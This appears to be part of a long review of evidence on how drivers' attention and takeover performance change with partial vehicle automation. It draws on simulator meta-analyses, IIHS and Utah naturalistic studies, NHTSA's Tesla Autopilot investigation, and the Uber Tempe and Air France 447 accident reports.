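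Takeovers took 2.72 seconds on average, and a car at 30 m/s travels about 82 metres in that time. But the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because drivers take longer when they have more time. Drivers in one experiment took 0.87 seconds on average to brake for a bright red stop sign, while those in another had a 60-second countdown and took nearly 20 seconds. Across all the studies, takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. A slow takeover may therefore mean only that the driver saw no need to hurry.

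To isolate the effect of a single factor, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment.

| Difference between conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the deadline | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and without a task | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Visual task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
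| Takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Audible request, compared with a purely visual one | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The figures for closed eyes and audible requests come from five or fewer studies each. The two figures for secondary tasks suggest that much of the delay from using a phone comes from having to put it down before steering. A visual task adds much less delay if it leaves the hands free.

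Within experiments, takeover requests made people respond faster, but comparing averages across different experiments can misleadingly suggest the opposite. Takeovers averaged 2.75 seconds in conditions with a request and 2.40 seconds in those without one, probably because experiments without requests more often involved Level 2 automation, with participants who were already watching the road.

A driver who has just dealt with one failure responds a second sooner to the next. If failures become so rare that they are months apart, drivers may respond to each one more as they would to a first. However, part of the gain may come from practice with the simulator, and these experiments don't show how long the gain lasts.

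Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.82) between the average takeover time in a condition and its standard deviation, so conditions that slow the typical driver also tend to increase the variation between drivers. Martens and Zhang's (2020) slides on the meta-analysis, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, show collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

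*Trust rises, attention falls* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in Japan in which the car ahead braked hard and the system asked the driver to take over. In a group of 18 drivers, half responded within about 2.7 seconds, but one took 22.9 seconds. That driver alone raised the group's average from 2.5 to 3.7 seconds. At the simulated speed of about 80 km/h, a car would travel about 500 metres in 22.9 seconds, so a warning time long enough for the typical driver would have been far too short for this one.

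### Taking control and driving well again

A driver's first touch of the brake or wheel shows only that the driver has begun to act. Martens and Zhang note that the meta-analysis covered takeover time, not takeover quality.

Zhang and colleagues describe two earlier reviews of how much warning drivers need. Radlmayr and Bengler concluded from 11 studies that people with more time take over later but better, and they considered less than seven seconds too little for a fully distracted driver. Walch and colleagues reviewed 17 studies and suggested that ten seconds was adequate. Drivers therefore appear to need roughly three times as long to take over well as they typically need to make a first response. SAE International's "at least several seconds" for Level 3 cars could give drivers enough time or too little, depending on how a manufacturer interprets it.

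Another review of takeover research found that some factors affected both how quickly drivers took over and how well they drove afterwards, including the time available, earlier takeovers, failures without a warning, and handheld devices. Fatigue, alcohol, trust and hands-free tasks also affected how well they drove afterwards. A tired driver could therefore pass a response-time test and still handle an emergency badly.

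A takeover request can also draw the driver's eyes to the dashboard when the hazard is outside. The driver needs to read the message, but reading it leaves less time to look at the hazard. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a Level 3 simulator, where a tablet displayed the car's messages, including takeover requests. The share of time people spent looking at the tablet was more than five times as large during takeovers as during automated driving. Cai and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment in which the share of people's gaze on the instruments rose to 40% after a takeover request, then fell below 30% once they were driving manually.

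### Workload, glances and secondary tasks

Level 2 drivers often get no request to take over, so where they look beforehand matters more. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 papers, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared Level 2 driving with manual driving. Nearly half of the experiments took place on real roads. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

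| Level 2 compared with manual driving | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.04 lower | 0.15 lower to 0.08 higher |
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 more |
| Secondary tasks, all samples | 0.28 more | 0.05 to 0.51 more |
| Secondary tasks, three simulator samples | 0.76 more | 0.48 to 1.03 more |
| Secondary tasks, seven real-road samples | 0.11 more | 0.07 less to 0.29 more |

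The result for glances is the most convincing. People looked more at the instrument panel, which they may have good reason to check while supervising the system, but they also looked more at other places off the road, by 0.40 standard deviations. There was no sign of publication bias, the tendency to publish striking results and leave others unpublished. The size of the effect varied a lot between experiments, so it probably depends on the road, the system and the instructions.

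The evidence that people take up more secondary tasks is weaker. Most of the overall effect comes from three simulator samples, and the effect on real roads could be zero. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias, so even the small overall effect may be an overestimate. Drivers may take more risks in a simulator because they can't get hurt, although people in road experiments may behave better than usual when a researcher is watching.

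Overall, workload was about the same with automation as without it. Reaction-time tests suggested slightly more workload with automation, while drivers' own ratings suggested less, but only when the experimenters had given them a secondary task. Without one, drivers found supervising about as demanding as driving. This undermines the idea that Level 2 systems free up mental capacity for drivers to look for hazards. Drivers also have a reason to stop supervising if it takes as much effort as driving but gives them less to do.

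In the simulator study by Cai and colleagues, participants had no phone or other secondary task, and they looked through the windscreen for about the same share of the time in automated mode as when driving by hand (p = 0.51). In automated mode they looked at the speedometer only a third as much and at the tablet more. But the windscreen measure included looking at the scenery, so it can't show whether drivers were watching the road.

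Cai and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which participants had other things to do. The share of their gaze on the road fell from 75% in manual driving to 41% in automated driving. Competing tasks seem to make a large difference, as in the older experiments with gauges.

All these comparisons are between driving with automation and driving without it. They support the claim that people watch the road less when a car drives itself, but they don't show that people watch less as the automation becomes more reliable. To test that, researchers would have to give different groups systems that fail at different rates.

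### Trust and mind-wandering

A person can also look at the road while thinking about something else. In *Trust rises, attention falls*, 55 people who had never used Level 2 automation supervised a simulated car on a Japanese expressway for 15 minutes. Before the drive, each person heard one of three five-minute briefings. One gave basic instructions, one explained how the system worked, and one focused on its limits. Participants rated their trust in the system from 0 to 100 at four points. After the drive, they estimated how much of it they had spent thinking about things unrelated to driving.

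People whose trust had grown more reported more mind-wandering. The correlation was weak (0.30, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.52), so growth in trust accounts for about 9% of the variation in mind-wandering. People who scanned the road and mirrors in a more orderly way reported less mind-wandering, but they did not respond measurably faster to the takeover request.

The title claims more than the data support. Average trust was 54 at the start, 58 after the briefing, 69 after a short practice drive and 68 after the main drive. Trust therefore rose mainly during the practice, not during the 15 minutes of supervision, although the emergency at the end may have lowered the last rating. The experiment also did not track attention over time. People rated their mind-wandering once, from memory, and the eye-tracking results cover only 24 seconds of the drive. Trust may have made people's minds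 wander, but people who weren't paying attention may also have trusted the system more because they saw nothing to worry about.

The briefings made no clear difference to how trust developed. People who heard about the system's limits did not report less mind-wandering, and their median response time to the takeover request was 2.8 seconds, compared with 2.1 seconds for those who learned how the system worked. Like the Volvo training, the briefing on limits seems to have had less influence than a few minutes in a car that worked well.

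Trust may do less harm when the car issues a takeover request. In another experiment, people with more trust were not consistently slower to respond to these requests, though the results don't rule out a modest delay. The cars in the Volvo experiments issued no request, so trusting the car meant waiting for it to brake.

### Experiments that bear on severity

To test whether rarer failures lead to worse accidents, an experiment would have to vary how often the system fails and record how hard the cars hit. Very few experiments have done this. A 2014 simulator study by Niklas Strand and colleagues comes close. They compared automation that controlled only speed with automation that also steered, and made the automatic braking fail either partly or completely. People drove worse after failures of the more automated system, and worse after complete failures than partial ones. This supports the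 lumberjack effect in driving, but the study varied how much the system did, not how often it failed. We also can't tell from worse driving how much harm each collision would have caused.

The Volvo researchers counted any contact with the obstacle as a crash, however fast the car was going, so their crash count doesn't reflect severity. At 70 km/h and three seconds from the obstacle, a driver who brakes hard within about 1.6 seconds stops in time. One who brakes hard after two seconds hits it at about 37 km/h, and one who never brakes hits it at 70 km/h. If the obstacle were a pedestrian, the risk of death on Monfort and Mueller's curve would be below 10% at 37 km/h and slightly above 50% at 70 km/h.

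There is some evidence that the worse kind of crash occurred. According to the Volvo researchers, the five people who hit the bag in the second experiment did not intervene, so they presumably hit it at close to full speed. But nobody drove by hand or supervised a less reliable car for comparison, so these crashes can't show that reliability made the average accident worse.

Takeover times are only indirect evidence about harm per accident. The extra delay from holding a phone, for example, could make a serious crash worse or turn a near miss into a minor collision. To estimate the overall effect, researchers would need the full distribution of response times, counting the drivers who never responded.

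A direct test would also be expensive. If impact speeds have a standard deviation of 20 km/h, researchers would need about 28 crashes in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15 km/h difference between them. If 28% of drivers crash, as in the Volvo experiments, each group needs 100 drivers. If the group with the less reliable car watches more closely and only 5% of them crash, that group needs 560, and each driver has to supervise the car for half an hour before anything happens.

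## What drivers do with partial automation on public roads

Drivers on public roads face real danger, and studies there can last for weeks instead of half an hour. In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit a car with cameras and log its speed and whether the automation is on while people drive as they normally would. Analysts later watch the video and note when the driver looks away, picks up a phone or lets go of the wheel. They can then compare the same people with the system on and off, and early and late in the study.

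Studies on public roads give researchers less control over conditions than experiments do. Drivers decide when to switch the automation on, so driving with and without it may also differ in traffic, weather and the driver's mood. Researchers also don't stage failures. If a driver looks at a phone for four seconds, the car usually drives on without incident, so these studies can't measure the probability that a driver misses a failure.

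### Google's commuters

Google ran one of the earliest trials in autumn 2012, when it lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees who did not work on the project (Waymo, *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles*, 2015). The employees drove to the motorway and merged by hand, then settled into a single lane and switched the system on.

Some drivers stopped supervising altogether. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reports that test users napped, put on make-up and fiddled with their phones at up to 56 mph. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) quotes a New York Times article in which two former Google engineers described employees climbing into the back seat and out of an open window while the car was moving.

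A couple of days after the napping incident, Google gave up on designs that need a human to take over, according to a Reuters report quoted by CleanTechnica (2017). John Krafcik, who was running Waymo by 2017, said people found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". Google's next prototype had no pedals or steering wheel (Fortune, 2015). Waymo has kept to that decision, and by spring 2026 its driverless taxis were giving 500,000 paid rides a week. Remote staff advise cars that get stuck but don't drive them.

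The trial had a large effect on the industry, but it is weak evidence about attention. The published accounts don't report how many employees behaved like this or for how long, and Krafcik joined in 2015, after the trial. Google's staff may also have trusted Google's engineers more than a customer would.

### The first month in a Volvo

More systematic evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes volunteers who each drove a borrowed car for a month. Ten of them had a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also keeps the car centred in its lane. After a month, these ten were more than three times as likely to show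 signs of disengagement while using Pilot Assist as they had been at the start.

That figure was corrected after IIHS found errors in how analysts had coded the Volvo footage and had all of it recoded. The researchers also withdrew their results for ten drivers of a Range Rover Evoque with cruise control alone, because that data had not gone through the same checks.

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) added 19 Volvo drivers to the original ten. A researcher trained each person for about 90 minutes and told them to use the car as they would their own. Analysts looked for activities lasting at least half a second that take both the eyes and the hands, such as holding a phone, pressing buttons, eating or grooming. The analysis covers about 139 hours and 8,600 miles, all on motorways and similar roads at over 25 mph.

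Volvo changed the software twice during the study, so Reagan and colleagues divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which kept the automated steering on in curves, tunnels and at exits where it used to switch off. Group C drove after the second, which made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The table shows the share of driving time each group spent on distracting activities.

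| Group and period | Manual driving | Cruise control alone | Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 7.6% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 14.7% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 16.3% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 17.9% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

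At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand. By the second fortnight, their distraction with Pilot Assist had more than tripled and was above the manual level. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) concludes that all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but this was true of groups A and B only in the second fortnight.

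The rise in groups A and B is also based on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes in the second fortnight, so its 24.7% is about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent eating, grooming or doing similar activities. A couple of long meals at the wheel could produce that figure. On this overall measure, the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving is statistically clear only for group B in the second fortnight and group C in the first.

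The evidence for the most dramatic number, an odds ratio of about 17 for taking both hands off the wheel, is weaker still. In the 2024 analysis, this ratio compares Pilot Assist with manual driving, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 88. IIHS says in its correction that the first ten drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning, but the increase over the month is roughly tenfold. These drivers had both hands off for 6.2% of one hour in the second fortnight, which is less than four minutes. Group B hardly ever let go of the wheel.

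Group C supplies far more data, but it differed from the other groups in three ways. The researchers recruited people who drove more on motorways, trained them with more emphasis on the systems' benefits than their limits, and gave them a car with newer software. Any of these differences could explain why the group was distracted from the first fortnight. Reagan told IIHS that the team could not say for sure whether the software changes mattered. This uncertainty is unfortunate because a car whose steering assistance drops out less often is close to the comparison that the simulator experiments lack.

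Cruise control alone had no consistent effect on distraction. Group A was less distracted with it than when driving manually. In the second fortnight, group B was more distracted with it than when driving manually, and group C showed little difference. A driver using only cruise control still has to steer, and soon looks back at the road if the car starts to drift. Lane centring takes away that cue, which may be why larger changes followed the use of Pilot Assist. But few drivers used cruise control alone once they knew both systems, so the comparison is rough.

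### Where Tesla drivers look

Eating and holding a phone are indirect signs of inattention, because a person can do either while watching the road. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) tracked glances directly, using 290 occasions when drivers on the motorway switched off Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, in non-critical situations.

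Drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Autopilot on than after they took over. Their most frequent and longest glances away were down or to the centre of the dashboard and unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. They made fewer driving-related glances away from the road with Autopilot on, so they weren't using the spare capacity to check around the car more often. They also didn't make up for looking away by looking ahead for longer afterwards.

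Part of the difference may come from why drivers take over. A driver about to leave the motorway needs to look at the road more, whether or not the car has been steering. *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research* (Wu, 2026) describes newer MIT work which found that behaviour and traffic change several seconds before a transfer of control. The moments just before and after a takeover are therefore not a fair sample of driving with and without automation.

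*Visual attention and steering wheel control* examined what happened when 16 Tesla owners switched Autopilot on. Glances down and to the centre of the dashboard rose above 18% immediately, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. A vigilance decrement would have taken time to appear, so owners who already know the system seem either to relax as soon as it starts or to start it because they want to do something else.

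### The Utah study and its days without automation

Researchers at the University of Utah reached a more reassuring conclusion in a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US charity. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) followed 30 commuters who had never used Level 2 automation. Each drove one of five Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo and Nissan models for six to eight weeks.

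Before and after those weeks, the commuters drove on two motorways with a researcher in the car. A device on the forearm vibrated every three to five seconds, and they pressed a button as soon as they felt it. Slower presses mean that driving takes up more of a person's mental capacity. The table gives average response times in milliseconds.

| Road and session | Manual driving | With automation | Difference |
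|---|---|---|---|
| Straight motorway, before | 431 | 476 | 45 |
| Straight motorway, after | 419 | 439 | 20 |
| Winding motorway, before | 435 | 483 | 48 |
| Winding motorway, after | 434 | 479 | 45 |

Supervising was harder work than driving, and weeks of practice made it easier only on the straight road. Strayer and colleagues interpret the slower responses as a sign that people paid more attention to the road when the automation was on. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because the button test measures how much capacity a task takes up but not where the attention goes. A driver who keeps checking the dashboard to see whether the steering is still on would also be slow to press the button. Recordings of brain activity showed no effect of automation or practice on workload or visual engagement, though they were less sensitive than the button test.

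Strayer and colleagues told drivers not to use the automation on their commutes on one randomly chosen day each week, which the IIHS studies did not do. They coded video from that day and from one ordinary day with similar weather, 297 hours in all. During the first viewing, they put painter's tape over the part of the monitor that showed whether the automation was on, so that the coders wouldn't know.

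On days when drivers could choose to use the automation, they texted more with it on than while driving by hand (p = 0.03), but not significantly more than on days when they had to drive by hand throughout (p = 0.49). Signs of fatigue followed the same pattern. Of the activities the researchers coded individually, only listening to the radio was clearly more common with automation than on the days without it.

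This is probably explained by when people used the system. They had it on more than 70% of the time overall, but less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks. Drivers also tend to put their phones down in such conditions. A study that compares automated driving with driving that people chose to do manually, as the IIHS studies do, will therefore make automation look more distracting than it is. Restricting the comparison to fast roads helps but doesn't remove differences in traffic.

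Phone use also rose week by week in the Utah study, both with and without automation. Drivers may have been getting used to an unfamiliar car and to the cameras as much as to the automation. The Volvo data partly support this explanation, since distraction during manual driving also rose in groups A and C.

Automation may still have affected attention in the Utah study. In most cases, results from the days without automation fell between those for automated driving and those for manual driving that drivers had chosen, as expected if selection explained part of the difference and automation the rest. With 30 drivers, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Vasta and Biondi's average effect for secondary tasks on real roads was small and possibly zero, which is compatible with both sets of findings.

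Two other results from Utah suggest that drivers relaxed over time. Drivers who got warnings from the car, mostly for not holding the wheel, got them more often as the weeks passed (p = 0.002). In surveys, participants said they did more things unrelated to driving when the automation was on, and became more comfortable letting their minds wander. Strayer and colleagues compare this with the model in *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019), in which people first learn a system, then test its limits and finally come to rely on it too much. The Utah drivers showed signs of the second stage but no strong signs of the third, though six to eight weeks may be too short to reach it.

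### How much looking away is sensible

Some of the glances away from the road that cameras record may reflect good judgement, if drivers save them for easy stretches. Morando, in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, found that where drivers look depends closely on the lighting, whether they are following another car and whether the automation is active. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) compared a mathematical model of multitasking with eye-tracking data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles. The model slightly overestimated the length of drivers' glances at the car's interior with lane centring on and slightly underestimated it with lane centring off.

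None of these studies measured how often the cars fail on easy roads or how quickly a failure there turns into a collision, so they can't show whether drivers look away too much. Reagan and colleagues accept that, other things being equal, a distracted driver should be safer with lane centring and cruise control than without them. It is unclear whether that benefit outweighs any extra distraction.

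Long glances away from the road matter most for harm per accident, because they can delay braking the most. Group C's distracting activities averaged 19 seconds with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, compared with 10 seconds in manual driving. But a driver who eats for 19 seconds may be looking ahead the whole time, so these durations can't be used to estimate impact speeds.

Crashes would be better evidence, but studies this small almost never record one. The 29 Volvo drivers covered roughly 2,000 miles with Pilot Assist on. Even if they crashed once every 100,000 miles, the chance of any crash over that distance would be about 2%. One unusual participant can also dominate the results. A driver in group C who liked to steer with a leg accounted for 87% of that group's hands-free driving with cruise control in the second fortnight.

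### Hands-free systems and city streets

The Volvo system required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Some newer systems allow hands-free driving and use a camera to check whether the driver is looking at the road. In 2018 and 2019, 14 people in the Boston area each drove a hands-free Cadillac for a month. Just before the system handed control back, they had their hands off the wheel 78% of the time but their eyes on the road about 80% of the time. Driving hands-free therefore doesn't necessarily mean looking away, and the camera may be part of the reason. Drivers with no hands on the wheel took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on it.

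The Cadillac system disengaged 265 times in 5,514 miles, or about once every 21 miles, so its drivers had regular reminders that it could stop. Drivers of newer systems may get far fewer. In *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, a study of 47 vehicles, people used Level 2 features mostly on motorways, and for about a third of the time on trips where they used them. According to TechSpot, Tesla owners now also use Full Self-Driving, which is still a Level 2 system, on crowded city streets and neighbourhood roads.

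Evidence about drivers' attention in partially automated cars is mostly anecdotal. CCJ's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* (2026) describes a 1,000-mile test by an independent evaluator, AMCI Testing. AMCI found that the system's control of the car was much better, but that smooth driving led people to lower their guard and fail to step in when the system made a sudden error. This is the evaluator's judgement, not a measured change in behaviour.

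Raffi Krikorian, who used to run Uber's self-driving division, has described a similar drift. According to DSHR's Blog, he at first used Full Self-Driving by default only on motorways, then tried it on a local road and made a habit of it. After three years, the car behaved strangely in a turn and hit a wall as he took the wheel. His experience leading a team that trained safety drivers did not prevent the crash. His memory of those seconds is hazy, and a single case can't show how common this is.

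The largest recent dataset includes city driving but has no driver-facing video. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of 99 vehicle models. It studied the 6,206 in which the driver continued in the same lane, excluding turns, lane changes and stops at lights. When the driver braked or steered, that action began before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases, so drivers seem to have chosen to make most of these takeovers.

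In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

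This doesn't necessarily mean that they took over badly, because a car takes time to slow down and the gap keeps shrinking for a while even when an alert driver brakes. Drivers were also more likely to take over when the gap was closing faster than it would have under a model of human braking, which suggests that many of them were watching closely. But the data include only takeovers, so they leave out any failure that the driver never noticed.

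## Investigations of individual accidents

Accident investigators often study failures that the driver never noticed, which takeover data leave out. They can recover the car's speed, the driver's braking and steering, and sometimes where the driver was looking in the last few seconds before the crash. Their reports also describe real collisions and injuries, so they provide more direct evidence about severity than the experiments and road studies do.

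### Autopilot crashes with little or no braking

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot because of crashes at emergency scenes and closed the case in April 2024. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) is the closest thing to an official statement that inattention makes accidents worse. NHTSA argues that when a driver isn't paying attention and the car encounters something Autopilot can't handle, "crash outcomes are often severe because neither the system nor the driver reacts appropriately".

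NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For the first 446, analysts examined video, data recorders and logs from the cars. For the other 510, which came from mandatory crash reports, they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions and had video and logs for only some.

In 211 of the 956 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people. For 109 of the 211 crashes, analysts could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, for five to ten seconds in 40, for two to five seconds in 42 and for less than two seconds in eight.

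In 59 of the 109 crashes, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. At 30 m/s (67 mph), the speed in the earlier braking example, a driver with five seconds could wait nearly three seconds before braking hard and still avoid the crash.

Few drivers used that time to brake or steer. In the 135 crashes where analysts could establish the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. One second of hard braking slows a car by only about 7 m/s (16 mph), so unless the car braked by itself, most of these drivers hit the hazard at close to their original speed.

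One of the fatal crashes happened in July 2023, when a Model Y on a rural highway in Virginia hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the site, and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it. The drivers in these crashes had satisfied Autopilot's checks on their engagement, which Tesla agreed to strengthen in a December 2023 recall.

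NHTSA worked out the visibility times in hindsight, and a driver who sees a hazard may not realise that the car will not respond to it. In the Volvo track experiments, some drivers looked straight at the obstacle and still hit it, because they expected the car to brake. Some of the Tesla drivers may have made the same mistake, so late braking doesn't prove that they were looking away.

### Why the type of crash matters

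NHTSA sorted the 956 crashes into categories. The table adds the share of each category that was fatal.

| Category | Crashes | Fatal crashes | Share fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 | 6.2% |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 | 0% |
| Driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 | 0% |
| Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 75 | 1 | 1.3% |
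| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 | 2.4% |
| Autopilot unrelated or not fully on | 81 | 7 | 8.6% |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Other | 37 | 0 | 0% |

Frontal crashes were more than twice as likely to be fatal as the 956 crashes overall. They also fit NHTSA's description of a disengaged driver and a system that doesn't react, so the table could be read as evidence that inattention makes crashes deadlier.

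The accidental steering overrides are evidence against that reading. In these crashes, the driver turned the wheel just hard enough to cancel the automated steering, apparently without realising it. Cruise control kept the car moving, and it drifted out of its lane. NHTSA also blames these crashes on driver disengagement combined with Autopilot's design, yet none of the 111 was fatal. Such a large difference in fatalities between these crashes and the frontal ones is unlikely to be due to chance.

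Drivers were inattentive in both categories, so the difference in deaths must come largely from something else, most likely the type of collision. A car that drifts into a roadside barrier often hits it at a shallow angle and loses speed gradually, while one that runs into a stopped lorry loses most of its speed at once.

The share of crashes that were fatal was highest in the group where Autopilot was unrelated or not fully on. The difference between this group and the frontal crashes could easily be due to chance, but the comparison gives no evidence that crashes under Autopilot are unusually deadly. The group is not a fair control, because it mixes different types of crash and because a death makes it more likely that someone will ask whether Autopilot was involved. Minor crashes of every type are also less likely to reach NHTSA.

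A fairer test would compare injuries in cars that approached similar obstacles at similar speeds, grouped by whether the driver braked early, late or not at all. NHTSA had some of the data for this but published no such comparison. Its explanation of the severe outcomes is still plausible, because a car hits harder when the driver hasn't braked, but it is based on physics and a review of cases rather than a measured difference in severity.

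NHTSA found crashes with late or absent evasive action across all of Tesla's hardware versions, but it didn't report whether these crashes became more or less common as the hardware improved. Its findings therefore don't establish that better automation made matters worse.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 driving itself at about 44 mph, with one safety driver at the wheel. In its 2019 report, the NTSB reconstructed what the system and the driver did before the impact.

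The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it wasn't designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing and never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path.

The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such situations, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to act in the meantime. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

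The safety driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. The driver looked up about a second before impact and took the wheel about 0.02 seconds before it, but did not brake until after the collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

A driver braking as hard as in the earlier examples could have stopped in time by starting to brake about 1.4 seconds before reaching her. Braking one second before would have cut the impact speed to about 24 mph. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, a pedestrian's risk of death is roughly one in three at 39 mph and well below 10% at 24 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

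Volvo's automatic emergency braking was also off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, it prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations on how Herzberg moved, and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and described prolonged visual distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber for lacking adequate ways to counter that complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the drivers, but managers rarely checked the footage. Koopman and Osyk later warned against relaxing oversight in this way.

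The Tempe crash is a poor example of nearly perfect automation, however. The New York Times reported that month that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention. Most of those interventions presumably didn't prevent accidents, but they must have regularly reminded the driver that the car made mistakes. The crash shows that a supervisor can stop watching even a system that often needs help, but not that this driver would have watched more closely if the system had been worse.

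### Air France 447

Airline pilots have much more training than motorists, and their automation is far more reliable than Uber's was. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the crew had to fly by hand. Just over four minutes later, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

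France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report on the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2012. The airspeed readings were unreliable for only about a minute, and the standard response was to hold a steady nose angle and engine power. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but according to the BEA, the crew never recognised the stall and so never tried to recover from it.

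The pilots lacked manual flying skill and a grasp of the current situation, both of which Bainbridge expected operators to lose. Autopilots normally fly the aircraft at cruising altitude, and the crew had not been trained to fly manually or handle unreliable airspeed readings at that altitude. The captain, who was on a rest break, returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling.

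Long reliance on autopilots was probably not the only cause. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct response seemed like a mistake. The BEA also considered the effect of surprise. Nobody measured the pilots' manual skill before the flight, so the report can't distinguish skill they had lost from skill they had never acquired.

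The accident also differs from a silent Level 2 failure because the autopilot switched itself off and alerted the crew, as a Level 3 car does when it issues a takeover request. DSHR's Blog, in a comment, incorrectly lists it among cases in which a person decided to take control from a computer. The pilots responded within seconds, but wrongly, and their response turned a brief instrument fault into a disaster.

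In the formula for expected damage, lost skill and awareness raised the miss probability in this accident. They had little effect on harm per accident, because when an airliner falls into the sea from cruising height, everyone on board usually dies, whatever the crew did beforehand. Cars crash at widely varying speeds, so a driver's late or clumsy response can affect the severity of the crash more.

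### Two hands-free crashes in 2024

Cars now record much more about their drivers than Uber's test car or an old airliner did, as in the San Antonio crash, where a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda. The car ahead of the Ford had changed lanes to avoid the Honda, but the NTSB concluded that this car was at least five seconds ahead and had not blocked the driver's view of the Honda. The road was straight and lit, and the driver had a clear view of the Honda's position for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds. Hard braking over the last 2.4 seconds would have stopped the Ford in time.

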